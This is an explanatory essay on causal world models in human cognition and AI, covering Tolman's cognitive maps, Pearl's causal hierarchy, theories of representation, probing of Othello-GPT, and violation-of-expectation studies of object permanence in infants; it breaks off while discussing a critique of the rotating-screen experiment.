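# Causal world models in human cognition and AI: representing objects, causes and agents

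## The idea of an inner model of the world

A world model is an internal representation of part of the world that a person, animal or machine can use to work out what is true now, what will happen, or what would happen if it acted. Psychologists have used the idea since the 1940s to explain how people and animals cope with new places and problems. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) adopted the idea, dropped it for a while, and now use the term for several quite different kinds of program. A causal model is a world model that also specifies what causes what, so it predicts what an action would change as well as what usually happens.

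Suppose an onlooker watches a ball roll along a table and pass behind a screen. The ball clinks against a cup that the onlooker cannot see, and the cup starts to tip. Someone sitting at the table reaches round the screen and catches the cup.

The light that reaches the onlooker's eye forms patches of colour. A red patch slides up to a grey edge and vanishes, and a moment later a brown patch moves in from the side. Like almost anyone, the onlooker assumes that the ball still exists behind the screen, that it kept moving and hit something, and that the blow made the cup tip. The onlooker also assumes that the hand moved because a person heard the clink, guessed what was happening and wanted to save the cup, not because something pushed it. The onlooker has thus added three things to the patches of colour: objects (bounded things that hold together, keep their identity and go on existing out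 of sight), causes, and an agent (something that acts for goals in the light of what it perceives or believes).

### Craik's models and Tolman's rats

The psychologist Kenneth Craik, in *The Nature of Explanation* (1943), proposed that brains reason by running models of the world. He split reasoning into three steps. A person translates an outside process into symbols, derives other symbols from them, and then translates the result back, either by acting on it or by noticing that the prediction has come true. An engineer can work out this way whether a bridge will bear a train without building it.

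Machines could already do something similar. Kelvin's tide predictor, an assembly of pulleys on levers, added together oscillations of various frequencies to give the height of the tide at a chosen place. It looks nothing like the sea, but Craik's definition requires only that a model have a similar "relation-structure" to the thing it imitates, meaning that it works in the same way in whatever respects matter at the moment. Craik expected every such model to break down somewhere, since it is a different thing from its original and will have some properties that the original lacks. An animal with a "small-scale model" of its surroundings and of its own possible actions could try out alternatives in its head and react to situations before they arose. Craik's account was a hypothesis, and he admitted that the evidence from anatomy and electrophysiology was scanty.

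Behavioural evidence came from rats. The main account of animal learning at the time was stimulus-response theory, which Clark Hull worked out most fully. As Goodman (2021) explains in *Place vs. Response Learning*, Hull held that animals acquire habits. A stimulus comes to trigger a response, and the link strengthens each time the response leads to something that reduces a drive such as hunger. On this account, a rat that knows its way through a maze has learned a series of turns triggered by what it sees and touches, so it should learn little from a maze with no food in it. If its usual path is blocked, it should not know where the food is and should take whichever path most resembles the old one.

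Edward Tolman, a psychologist at Berkeley, disputed both predictions. In 1930 he and Charles Honzik let some rats find food at the end of a maze every day, while others explored the same maze for ten days without finding any. The second group kept entering dead ends. These rats first found food on the eleventh day, and by the next day they were making about as few errors as the first group. The natural interpretation is that they had already learned the layout but had no use for it until then.

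Tolman's short-cut experiment of 1946, with Ritchie and Kalish, is more famous but has held up less well. The rats learned to cross a platform and follow a path with several right-angled turns to some food. The experimenters then blocked that path and opened 18 new ones that fanned out from the platform. Path 6 led almost straight to where the food had been. According to Public Radio East's *Of Rats and Men* (2013), rats that had learned only which behaviour brought reward would probably have taken path 9 or 10, the ones most like the old route. But 19 of 53 rats (36%) chose path 6, compared with about 8% expected by chance. Tolman concluded that the rats had something like a map, and in 1948 he called it a "cognitive map", the term still used today.

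Other laboratories mostly failed to get the same result. In *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, Duvelle and Grieves (2026) reviewed 47 experiments from 13 published studies, including Tolman's, and found that subjects took the short cut more often than chance in only 17% of them. In 32%, subjects favoured the paths next to the old route, much as a habit theorist would expect. Duvelle and Grieves found no single factor that explains why Tolman's rats did so well. They think the wider case for cognitive maps survives, because it rests on other behaviour and on brain research. In one later experiment, *Shortcutting from self-motion signals reveals a cognitive map in mice*, mice learned to find food at two separate sites and then took a short cut between them that they had never rehearsed.

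Rats can also navigate by habit. Goodman describes a cross-shaped maze in which a rat always starts from the north arm and finds food in the west arm. The rat can succeed by learning where the food is or by learning to turn right, and its behavior during training is the same either way. To tell which it learned, the experimenter starts it from the south arm. A rat that learned the place now turns left, while a rat that learned the turn goes right and misses the food. Which kind of learning guides the rat depends on factors such as the amount of training and what it can see around the maze. The two kinds rely mainly on different parts of the brain.

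Moving the starting point is a small case of distribution shift, a difference between the situations a system learned from and those it now faces. A system could perform well on the familiar route by using either a map or a habit, and moving the starting point shows which one it uses.

### Training a network to predict

Early AI programs had models that people wrote by hand. SHRDLU, a system of the late 1960s, answered questions about toy blocks on a tabletop by consulting a model of them. Quanta Magazine's *'World Models,' an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* recounts that such models failed to scale to messier settings, and that by the late 1980s the roboticist Rodney Brooks had given up on them, declaring that "the world is its own best model". Neural networks revived the idea because people don't have to write their inner workings by hand.

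A neural network is a long calculation. It takes in words or pixels as numbers, and each layer multiplies and adds the numbers it receives until the last layer gives a prediction. The multipliers are called weights, and they normally stay fixed while the network runs. The numbers computed along the way are called activations, and they change with every input.

Training sets the weights. Engineers give a language model a stretch of text, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The training program then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have made the actual next token more probable, and repeats this over an enormous body of text. Engineers can also train a network on video by having it predict the next frame and penalising it according to how much its prediction differs from the real one.

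Next-word prediction makes no reference to balls, cups or people, but a system that keeps track of the cup can more easily continue a story about a ball, a screen and a clink. In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) notes more generally that engineers did not design next-word prediction to teach a network how the world changes, but the training text is full of events, actions and their consequences. A network might therefore learn a world model because it helps with prediction. It might also rely on what Quanta Magazine calls "bags of heuristics", rules of thumb that each fit some cases but do not form a consistent whole. Either could produce a low prediction error on familiar material.

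### Three senses of "world model", and a policy

In the loosest sense, a world model is a system that predicts the next observation. It gives the probability of each thing that might appear next, given what has appeared so far, or P(next observation | observations so far). After enough films of the table, such a system would learn that a hand often comes round the screen soon after a ball goes behind it, and it might draw that hand very well without representing anyone's choices.

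Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn to act by trial and error for reward, gave the term a narrower meaning. There, a world model is a transition model, P(next state | state, action). The state is the actual condition of the world, including whatever is behind the screen, and the action is what the system does. Before moving, a robot with such a model could compare reaching now, which keeps the cup safe, with waiting, which leaves it on the floor. Since the robot sees only part of the state, it has to estimate the rest from its history of observations and actions.

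A causal model also represents what depends on what. It can therefore be used to predict the results of changes that are not among a robot's possible actions, such as swapping the ball for a foam one or gluing the cup to the table. A transition model may also predict these results correctly if its state includes the relevant facts and it has learned how they matter, but the formula does not guarantee this.

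A policy differs from all of these because it maps situations to actions. Zhu defines it as a probability distribution over actions, given the history and the task. Someone whose hand shoots out at every clink is following a policy that works well at this table, though they may have no model of cups. Hull's rats also had policies. A policy and a model can work together, as in a system that David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber described in 2018. It could practise a video game inside its own learned model of the game, and so improve its policy without playing the real game.

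### Seeing, doing and imagining otherwise

The computer scientist Judea Pearl draws a causal model as a graph, with a point for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. Four yes-or-no variables are enough for the table:

- B: the ball strikes the cup
- T: the cup tips
- H: the hand reaches round
- F: the cup falls to the floor

Arrows run from B to T, from B to H, since the clink of the strike prompts the reach, and from both T and H to F. The full model also needs a rule for each variable. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) defines a structural causal model as a set of such rules together with probabilities for the background factors the model leaves unexplained. In this example, the ball is on target in half of all rolls, and four cups in five are light enough to tip when struck, whatever the ball's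 aim. The person reaches if and only if there is a clink. A tipping cup falls unless the hand is there.

Pearl distinguishes three levels of causal question, and the probability that the cup will fall if the hand stays still is different at each level.

At the level of seeing, the question is how often something falls in the rounds where the hand happened to stay still. The person keeps still only when the ball has missed, so nothing falls in those rounds and P(F = 1 | H = 0) = 0.

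Doing means setting a variable from outside, which Pearl writes with the "do" operator. For example, somebody might hold the person's arm down regardless of what the ball does. This intervention deletes the arrow from B to H in the graph and leaves the other rules unchanged. The cup then falls whenever it tips, so P(F = 1 | do(H = 0)) = 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4.

The level of imagining otherwise concerns what would have happened in one particular round. Suppose the cup tipped and the hand caught it. Would the cup have fallen if the hand had stayed still? To answer this counterfactual question, we infer the background conditions from what did happen (the ball was on target and the cup was a light one), then set H to 0 and run the rules again. The cup falls with probability 1.

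A predictor trained only on films of the table would learn the zero and be right about every film. A robot that used the zero to decide what to do would hold still and let cups break. A transition model can go wrong in the same way if its data come from watching a person who heard clinks that weren't recorded in the data.

The levels are ordered, as Pearl's note *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy* explains, so a model that can answer counterfactual questions can also answer questions about interventions and observations, but the reverse does not hold. More films of the table would not show what holding the person's arm would do. The films would look the same if a string behind the screen tied the cup to the table so that it could tip but never fall, and then holding the arm would do no harm. Bareinboim and colleagues proved that, for almost all causal models, data from one level leave some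 questions at higher levels unanswered. Answering them requires some prior knowledge of the causal structure or an experiment.

### The term in 2026

By 2026 engineers were using "world model" for interactive video generators such as Google DeepMind's Genie line, for latent-space predictors, which forecast a compressed description of a scene instead of its pixels, and for simulators in which robots practise. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) counts at least six kinds of research object under the term, and the survey *World Models* (2026) reports that no definition is universally accepted. *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026), from Fei-Fei Li's company World Labs, sorts the field by output into renderers (pictures), simulators (states) and planners (actions), though a planner judged by its output alone is just a policy. ABC News reported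 in *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026) that Yann LeCun, whose company AMI Labs builds latent-space predictors, complained that "world model" was turning into a "buzzword". For LeCun it means something that lets an acting system predict the consequences of its own actions, which rules out a video generator that takes no actions as input, however good its pictures. Oh's *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) allows for "implicit" world models, which are predictive regularities inside a network that has no separate part for computing the next state. These are the hardest to identify, because deciding whether a network has one depends on what it takes for its activations to represent anything. The Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily, in *世界模型* (2026), reported in December that world models had no counterpart to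 the standard benchmarks for language models.

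## What it takes for a system to represent something

Harding (2023) points out in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* that machine-learning researchers often call any activation inside a network a "representation". In that sense every network represents its input, so there is nothing to investigate. Philosophers of cognitive science use the word more narrowly, for an inner state that carries information about something, that the system uses because it carries that information, and that can be wrong. Representations in this narrower sense can help explain why a system succeeds or fails at a task. For a world model, the system must also be able to reuse the state for different tasks.

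Four simple examples show how much each condition adds: tree rings, a thermostat, a lookup table, and an orrery (a clockwork model of the solar system).

### Information and use

A state carries information about something if the two reliably vary together. Trees add a ring each year, so the rings carry information about a tree's age. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) calls this natural information, which exists throughout the physical world and involves no mind. The metal strip in an old-fashioned thermostat carries information about the room's temperature because it bends as the room warms. A lookup table that stores a reply for every possible sequence of moves in noughts and crosses carries information about the board, since anyone who knows which entry the program has reached can work out the position. An orrery receives no signal from the planets, but if its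 maker set it correctly, its model planets are arranged like the real ones. The philosopher Nicholas Shea counts both correlation and correspondence as relations to the world that a system can exploit.

Information is therefore common. If carrying information were enough for representation, as Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) observe in *Use and usability*, a heart rate would represent excitement, and causes and effects would represent each other. The philosopher Fred Dretske based a theory of knowledge on natural information, but he distinguished such information from representation. He held that a representation must also have effects inside a system because of what it is about.

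Tree rings fail this test because the tree does nothing with the number of rings, even though a forester can count them. The thermostat passes because the bend in its strip opens a switch that turns off the heating, and the manufacturer chose the strip because its bend follows the temperature. An orrery on a shelf doesn't use the positions of its model planets. If somebody connected it to a telescope so that the arm holding the model Mars turned the telescope towards the real one, the combined machine would use the arm's position. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell notes that models like the orrery are tools that need a user, and that nobody understands well what plays the user's part inside a brain or a machine. In a neural network, the natural candidates are the later layers, which take in the activations of earlier layers.

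### Being wrong

Baker and colleagues compare two people, one of whom wears prism glasses that flip the image entering the eyes. Flipping an image loses no information, so both visual systems carry the same amount of information about where things are. But the person in the glasses reaches left for a cup that is on the right. We want to say that this person's visual system misrepresents the cup's position, but we can't justify that by the amount of information it carries.

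Jerry Fodor raised a related problem. Suppose an animal has an inner state that occurs when it sees a dog, but also when it sees a horse in poor light. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) asks what makes this state represent "a dog" rather than "a dog, or a horse in poor light". If it represented the second, it would be correct in both cases.

Ruth Millikan's 1984 answer relies on biological function. A heart is for pumping blood even when it fails to pump, because natural selection favoured animals whose hearts pumped. In the same way, a state represents whatever it had to match for its use to benefit the animal's ancestors. If the benefit came from reacting to dogs, the state represents dogs, and it is mistaken when a horse triggers it. A thermostat gets its function from its designer, who intended its strip to track the room's temperature. If a lamp placed under the thermostat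 warms the strip and turns off the heating in a cold room, the strip is wrong about the room's temperature, even though it is accurate about its own.

The best-known difficulty for Millikan's view is Donald Davidson's "Swampman", a physical duplicate of a man that comes into being in a swamp by chance. Swampman would behave just as the man does, but he has no evolutionary history, so on Millikan's theory his inner states represent nothing. Language models have not evolved either, but Shea's theory can still apply to them because it allows learning, as well as natural selection, to give a state its function. Harding adds that functions are easier to specify for trained networks than for animals, because engineers write down what the training is meant to improve. Specifying them is still not quite straightforward, since a model usually goes through several stages of training with different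 objectives.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes how a network could misrepresent something. Part of the network's task is to judge whether two faces show the same expression, and some of its activations normally form one pattern for "same" and another for "different". If the "same" pattern occurs when the expressions differ, and the network gives the wrong answer as a result, it has misrepresented the faces.

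*Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that a test for representation doesn't need error as a separate condition. The disagreement seems to me mostly about how to list the conditions, because a state with a function can always fail to perform it. But listing error separately suggests an extra experiment, described below.

### Reuse

The thermostat has now passed three tests, but its strip can only operate one switch, and few people would say it has a model of the room.

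Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, point out that a lookup table could predict noughts and crosses perfectly, though it would be unhelpful to call it a model of the game. Two sequences of moves that lead to the same board select unrelated entries. No part of the program stands for "a cross in the centre", so a programmer who wanted it to output which player holds the centre would have to fill in a second table.

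An orrery, a mechanical model of the solar system, can be used to answer many questions with the same gears. Mitchell describes a scale, due to the computer scientist Jacob Andreas, that runs from lookup tables through maps and orreries to simulators. A map of the solar system shows which planet is nearest the Sun, and an orrery also shows where Mercury and Earth will be relative to each other tomorrow. But an orrery cannot show how Earth's orbit would change if the Sun were five per cent heavier, because its gears reproduce the planets' motions and leave out gravity. A gravitational simulator can, which makes it a causal model in the sense of the previous section. Reuse is therefore a matter of degree, and a thermostat is near the minimum for a representation.

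### Probes and activation edits

Harding turned the first three conditions into experiments on language models. The test for information uses a probe, a small model trained to predict a chosen fact from a network's activations. A researcher runs the network on many inputs for which the fact is known, records the activations at some layer, and trains the probe on them while keeping the network's own weights fixed. The researcher then tests the probe on new inputs. The simplest kind, a linear probe, adds up the activations, each multiplied by a weight, to get a score for each possible answer. A nonlinear probe is a small neural network.

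The information that activations h carry about a fact Z is I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h), where H(Z) is the uncertainty about Z before h is known and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains afterward. A probe's average prediction loss cannot be lower than H(Z | h), so a low loss guarantees that h carries information about Z.

A successful probe shows only that the information is present in the activations. Activations preserve most of what was in the input, and a powerful enough probe can compute the answer itself. Similarly, the retina contains the information that a cat is present, but the brain still has to do most of the processing needed to recognise it. One safeguard is the control task, which John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced in 2019. The researcher gives each word a random label, so that a probe can succeed only by memorising the labels. If the probe still does well, its success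 with the real labels is little evidence of what the network represents. Another safeguard is to train the same probe on a network with random weights.

A probe can also find information that the network never uses. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg imagine a network whose activations have two parts. One part contains a good model of the world, but the later layers use only the other. And because a network can have thousands of activations, some weighted sum of them may well correlate with a simple fact by chance.

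Researchers test whether a network uses information by editing its activations while it runs and letting the remaining layers continue from the edited values. In Harding's scheme, an "ablate" edit blurs the information about one property, and if the network's performance then drops, the network was using that information. A "modify" edit pushes the activations towards a value the researcher chooses. A "correct" edit pushes them towards the true value in a case where the network went wrong. Suppose that BERT, a language model from Google, judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, possibly because it has taken "waltzes" for a verb. If an edit that makes the probes classify "waltzes" as a noun leads BERT to rate the sentence as more grammatical, then misrepresentation explains the error.

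An edit can change more than its target, because the same activations carry information about many properties. An edit aimed at whether a noun is singular might also disrupt the network's information about sentence structure, and that could be why the output changed. Harding therefore requires an edit to leave probe readings for other properties roughly unchanged. No one can check every other property, so the evidence that the network uses the targeted information is a matter of degree.

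### Criteria for a learned world model

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg combine these ideas into a definition. Their running example is a robot vacuum cleaner. The world W is the living room, and a camera α turns it into an image in X. The first part of the network, f₁, turns the image into activations in Z, and the second part, f₂, turns those into motor commands in Y. The candidate world model M is the robot's position on a floor plan. The activations contain this model if there is a simple function g, such as a linear probe, and a simple function φ from the room to the floor plan, such that

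g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w)

for every state w of the room. In other words, reading the position off the activations gives the same result as looking at the room and marking the plan. Both functions have to be simple, since otherwise g could do all the work, or M could be a meaningless jumble.

Further conditions exclude trivial cases:

- A world model is *learned* only if no equally simple function can read it straight off the input. Counts of which words occur near each other already contain a rough linear map of geography, so finding such a map inside a language model does not prove that the network worked it out.
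- It is *emergent* only if no equally simple function can read it off the output. A network trained to label reviews as positive or negative must contain that distinction somewhere.
- It is *causal* if its value determines at least some varying aspect of the output. In 2017 Alec Radford and colleagues found a single neuron that tracked sentiment in a network trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. When they fixed the neuron at one value the network wrote negative text, and at another it wrote positive text.
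- It is *local* if all this holds only for some situations. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg suspect that general-purpose systems will offer nothing better.

The equations need to hold only approximately, so a network can combine a world model with rules of thumb. The criteria also concern only the present state of the world, so a network could meet all of them without representing what any action would change. Applying them requires examining the inside of the network. A later section discusses the contrasting view that behaviour alone can reveal a model.

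### Othello-GPT

The most thoroughly studied case is a network that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves. Two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. Because a disc's colour depends on everything that has happened around it, Othello is a better test than noughts and crosses, where marks never change and the board can be read almost directly from the list of moves.

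In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer network, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal play. Each move was represented by one of 60 tokens, one for each square on which a player can place a disc. The researchers gave the network no information about the rules, the colours, or which squares were next to each other. After training, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To see whether it had memorised games, the researchers trained another copy without any games that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves. That copy still had an error rate of 0.02%.

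They then trained probes to read each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong at every layer, while nonlinear probes got the error down to 1.7%. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the worry that the nonlinear probes, and not the network, computed the board. The random-weights control partly answers this. The same kind of probe got over 25% of squares wrong when it read an untrained network, so much of the computation must have happened in the trained network.

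The researchers then picked a square and adjusted the network's activations until the probe's output for that square changed, for instance from white to black. Later layers partly restored the original disc, so the researchers repeated the change at each of those layers too. They then compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the edited board, counting each illegal move included and each legal move left out as an error. The network averaged 0.12 errors over 1,000 cases, compared with 2.68 without the edits. In another 1,000 cases, no legal game could produce the edited board, and the average was 0.06, compared with 2.59. This second result is the strongest in the paper because memorised games could not have helped the network.

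*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) relabelled the squares from the perspective of the player about to move, as "mine", "yours" or "empty". Linear probes then read up to 99.6% of squares correctly, compared with about 75% when the labels were "black" and "white". It makes sense for the network to encode the board this way, because the rule for a legal move is then the same on every turn. Linear probes do worse on black and white because recovering "black" from "mine" also requires knowing whose turn it is, and a weighted sum cannot combine the two facts correctly. A failed probe therefore also proves little, because the researchers may have tested for the wrong variable.

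The edits also became simpler. Adding a "mine" or "yours" vector to the activations flipped a disc with an average of 0.10 errors, and adding an "empty" vector removed a disc with an average of 0.02.

The edits matter because a network can contain information that it does not use. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a smaller, one-layer version of the network played legal moves about 95% of the time, and that a linear probe could read the board from it about as well as from the first layer of larger versions. But the one-layer version did not use that information to choose its moves, while a four-layer version did.

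Othello-GPT therefore meets the first two conditions. The edits also show that it can be wrong, since an edited network predicts moves that the actual game forbids. Harding's "correct" edit would test whether the network's natural errors also come from a wrong encoding of the board. A researcher would take one of the rare illegal predictions, look for a misread square, correct it, and check whether the prediction becomes legal. As for reuse, *MetaOthello* (2026) studied networks trained on more than one set of rules. Vectors from a probe for the classic game could also edit the board in a variant, and worked about as well there, so the networks apparently use a single encoding of the board for both games. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) repeated the basic experiment with seven families of language model and again found evidence of a board.

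### One board or many local rules?

Some researchers who looked at how Othello-GPT computes this were less impressed, because they found what looked like a "bag of heuristics". *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes one neuron that implements roughly this rule: if A4 was just played, and B4 and C4 are occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. The rule covers one small strip of the board and is sometimes wrong, because B4 might hold a disc of the other colour. Other neurons then have to compensate for the mistake.

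Singh and colleagues searched for such rules automatically and found that short ones described 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5 fairly well. They also switched off the neurons that respond to a particular pattern, such as a diagonal that makes a certain move legal. Outside the centre of the board, this cut the move's probability to under a tenth of its former value in 34% of cases, compared with 8% when a different pattern made the same move legal. So the network uses these rules, but it evidently has other ways of finding legal moves.

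Nanda and colleagues had already noticed that in the second half of a game, the network often determines the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the full board becomes readable. It must be using shortcuts that do not need the whole board. Even so, edits to the board late in the game changed its moves as expected, with an average of 0.11 errors.

I don't think any of this shows that Othello-GPT lacks a representation of the board. The rule about A4 updates that representation and the diagonal neurons read from it, so the network both builds and uses its representation through local rules. Kelvin's tide predictor computed with pulleys, and it was still a model of the tide. The network's design also makes local rules more likely. A person would update the board one move at a time, but a network with eight layers cannot carry out sixty updates in sequence, so it has to combine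 evidence from all the moves more or less at once.

The directions that represent the board also share structure. A full set of linear probes has 192 directions, one for each combination of 64 squares and three states. In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) replaced them with one vector r for each square, one vector f for each state, and a matrix B, computed from the activations, that records which state each square is in. The score for square s being in state c is rₛᵀ B f_c. This probe was 99% accurate, like the linear probes, with little more than half as many parameters. Replacing one square-and-state pair in B correctly changed which moves the network treated as legal, with almost no errors, and several such edits also worked when made together.

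The objection does weaken the stronger claim that Othello-GPT has learned the rules of Othello, because a rule about squares A4 to D4 doesn't apply elsewhere on the board. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, looked for the rules directly in the activations. Probes could distinguish legal moves from illegal ones, and moves onto an occupied square from moves that trap nothing or are played out of turn. The size of the change in activations from one move to the next also weakly predicted whether a move was illegal. It was larger for a random illegal move than for a random legal one about 68% of the time, where chance would be 50%. But Cao and colleagues left to future work the edits to the activations that would test whether the network uses this information. By the standard applied to the board, there is evidence that the activations carry information about the rules,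 but not yet that the network uses it.

The training data matter too. A version trained on championship games comes closer to the lookup table because, according to Cao and colleagues, it may accept a move after one opening and reject it after another that leads to the same board.

### What objects, causes and agents require

The squares on an Othello board never move, so a system can represent the board by representing only the state of each square. Representing balls, cups and hands takes more, because they move and there are more facts about them to represent.

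To represent an object, a system needs a state that persists while the object is out of sight and continues to affect predictions, such as when to expect a clink from behind the screen. It also has to individuate objects, so that two identical balls count as two and each keeps its identity as they move. Finally, it has to bind properties to the right object. A system that only registers "red", "blue", "ball" and "cup" cannot tell a red ball and a blue cup from a blue ball and a red cup. Lee and colleagues' matrix does a simple kind of binding, between squares and colours, but Othello-GPT never has to track a disc from one square to another because the discs don't move.

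To represent causes, a system must answer correctly about what happens under intervention. A system that represents the causes at the table has to make different predictions for when the hand happens to stay still and when somebody holds the arm down. An activation edit cannot establish this by itself, because it intervenes on the network and shows what causes what inside it, not whether the network represents causes in the world. Suppose an edit makes a network's activations encode a tipped cup. The network might treat the tipped cup as an observation and infer that the ball has struck it, or treat it as the result of an outside intervention and infer nothing about the ball. Both responses are sensible, so a test has to specify whether the edit represents an observation of the cup or an intervention on it.

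To represent an agent, a system must distinguish the agent's goals from its movements, and its beliefs from the facts. If the cup someone reaches for is a little further to the left than usual, an onlooker who represents the person's goal will expect the hand to take a new path to the cup, while one who has learned only the movement will expect the old path. If the cup is then moved without the person noticing, the onlooker should expect the hand to go where the person thinks the cup is. To make that prediction, the onlooker needs separate records of where the cup is and where the person believes it is, and must use the second.

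## How people represent objects

Much of what psychologists know about how people represent objects comes from studying babies. A four-month-old cannot talk, crawl or lift a cloth to look underneath, and has had little time to learn. If babies that young treat a ball hidden behind a screen as solid and still there, then representing objects does not require language or much practice handling them.

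### Cohesion, continuity and contact

The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke, in *Initial knowledge* (1994), proposed that young infants follow three principles when they work out what hidden objects are doing:

- Cohesion: an object moves as one connected, bounded unit.
- Continuity: an object moves along one connected, unobstructed path, so it cannot jump from place to place or pass through another solid object.
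- Contact: objects affect each other's motion if and only if they touch.

When a ball rolls behind a screen on a table, people use the principle of continuity to infer that it is still there. If a cup on the table begins to tip, they use the principle of contact to infer that something touched it.

These principles leave out a lot of everyday physics. In Spelke's experiments, young infants showed no sign of expecting an unsupported object to fall or a moving one to keep going smoothly, although they see both happen all the time. Spelke's explanation is that falling and smooth motion have exceptions, whereas no object of ordinary size ever jumps from one place to another.

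Renée Baillargeon, who also studies infants, thinks that cohesion and continuity follow from a single principle of persistence: other things being equal, objects persist, as they are, in time and space. According to *Object Individuation and Physical Reasoning in Infancy* (Baillargeon, Stavans and colleagues, 2012), a persisting object cannot vanish and reappear elsewhere, share its space with another object, break apart, or fuse with its neighbour. Persistence also rules out spontaneous changes of size, shape, pattern and colour, which Spelke's principles allow. The contact principle does not follow from persistence, because two balls that repelled each other at a distance would both still persist.

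### Looking longer at the impossible

Psychologists usually test what babies expect with the violation-of-expectation method, which *Intuitive physics learning in a deep-learning model inspired by developmental psychology* adapts for a neural network. An experimenter first habituates the baby by repeating an event until the baby loses interest, typically until looking time has halved. The experimenter then shows two new events, one of which breaks the principle being tested, and times how long the baby looks at each. Longer looking at the impossible event suggests that the baby expected something else.

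Kellman and Spelke (1983), in *Perception of Partly Occluded Objects in Infancy*, used habituation to test what babies see when something hides the middle of an object. Sixteen babies, about four months old, watched a rod slide back and forth behind a block. The experimenters then removed the block and showed either a complete rod or two short pieces with a gap where the block had been. Compared with the end of habituation, the babies at first looked 32.2 seconds longer at the two pieces but only 0.6 seconds longer at the complete rod, so they apparently found the complete rod familiar. Another sixteen babies had watched the top of the rod move while the bottom stayed still, and their looking rose by about 8 seconds for both displays, which shows that babies have no general preference for rods with gaps.

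When the rod behind the block stood still, babies showed no preference afterwards (they looked at the pieces for 4.6 seconds and the complete rod for 3.5), even though an adult would see one rod, with two ends that lined up and had the same colour. Babies seem to need the ends to move together through the scene, rather than across the eye. Spelke (2024), in *Précis of What Babies Know*, describes a later experiment in which babies still saw one rod when they and the rod were moved together, so that its image stayed in the middle of their view.

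The rotating screen experiment tested whether babies represent an object that is completely hidden. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget had found that babies younger than about nine months do not lift a cloth to get a toy underneath, and had concluded that for them the toy no longer exists. *Object permanence in five-month-old infants* (Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman, 1985) used a test that required no searching. Twenty-one babies, on average five months and 12 days old, watched a screen swing back and forth through 180 degrees like a drawbridge. The experimenters then stood a box behind it. In the possible event, the screen rose, hid the box, and stopped against it after 120 degrees. In the impossible event, the screen swung through the full 180 degrees, apparently passing through the box, then swung back to reveal the box intact.

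The impossible event repeated the movement that the babies had grown bored with, so a baby who had forgotten the box should have found the shorter swing more interesting. Instead, the babies looked longer at the impossible event, and a difference that large would arise by chance about four times in 10,000. For another 22 babies, the experimenters put the box to one side, out of the screen's way, and these babies showed no overall preference.

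Baillargeon (1987), in *Object Permanence in 3 1/2- and 4 1/2-Month-Old Infants*, found the effect again in babies of four and a half months, and in babies of three and a half months who habituated quickly. Perez and Feigenson (2022) describe a 1992 study by Spelke and others with even younger babies, aged two and a half months. The babies saw a ball roll behind a screen towards a wall. They looked longer when the screen lifted to show the ball on the far side of the wall than when it showed the ball stopped on the near side.

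A 1973 experiment by Ball, which Spelke recounts, provides evidence for the contact principle. Babies repeatedly saw one object go behind a screen, and then a second object, half hidden at the other side, began to move. With the screen gone, they looked longer than other babies did at an event in which the first object stopped short of the second. They had apparently inferred that the two objects touched, but this doesn't establish whether they thought the contact caused the second object to move.

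### Surprise or novelty?

Babies also look longer at things for duller reasons. They often prefer what is new, but if they have not finished taking something in, they may prefer what is familiar. Bogartz, Shinskey and Schilling (2000), in *Object Permanence in Five-and-a-Half-Month-Old Infants?*, showed with a simple model how this could explain the rotating screen. Let L be the general level of looking, S the effect of a change in the screen's swing since habituation, B the effect of a change in whether the box is there, and P the effect of impossibility. The model adds each effect when it applies and subtracts it when it does not. After habituation to the full swing with no box, it predicts:

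impossible event: L − S + B + P

possible event: L + S + B − P

The difference is 2(P − S). If babies prefer a new swing, as the original experimenters had assumed, S is positive and reduces the difference. But if babies still prefer the familiar swing, S is negative, and they will look longer at the impossible event even when P is zero.

Bogartz and colleagues tested whether babies look longer at an event because it is impossible or because of how new or familiar it is. They habituated three groups of babies to different events and then tested all 36 babies on the same four events. Looking times depended on what was new or familiar to each group, and whether an event was impossible made no detectable difference. In a second experiment, babies who had seen the first event fewer times were more likely to prefer the familiar swing.

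The 1985 control experiment is a problem for this explanation. Neither event was impossible there, so P drops out and the model predicts a difference of −2S. Babies should have preferred the familiar swing just as they did in the main experiment, but only those who saw the full swing first did so, and only on their first pair of trials. A study of 36 babies could also have missed a modest effect of impossibility.

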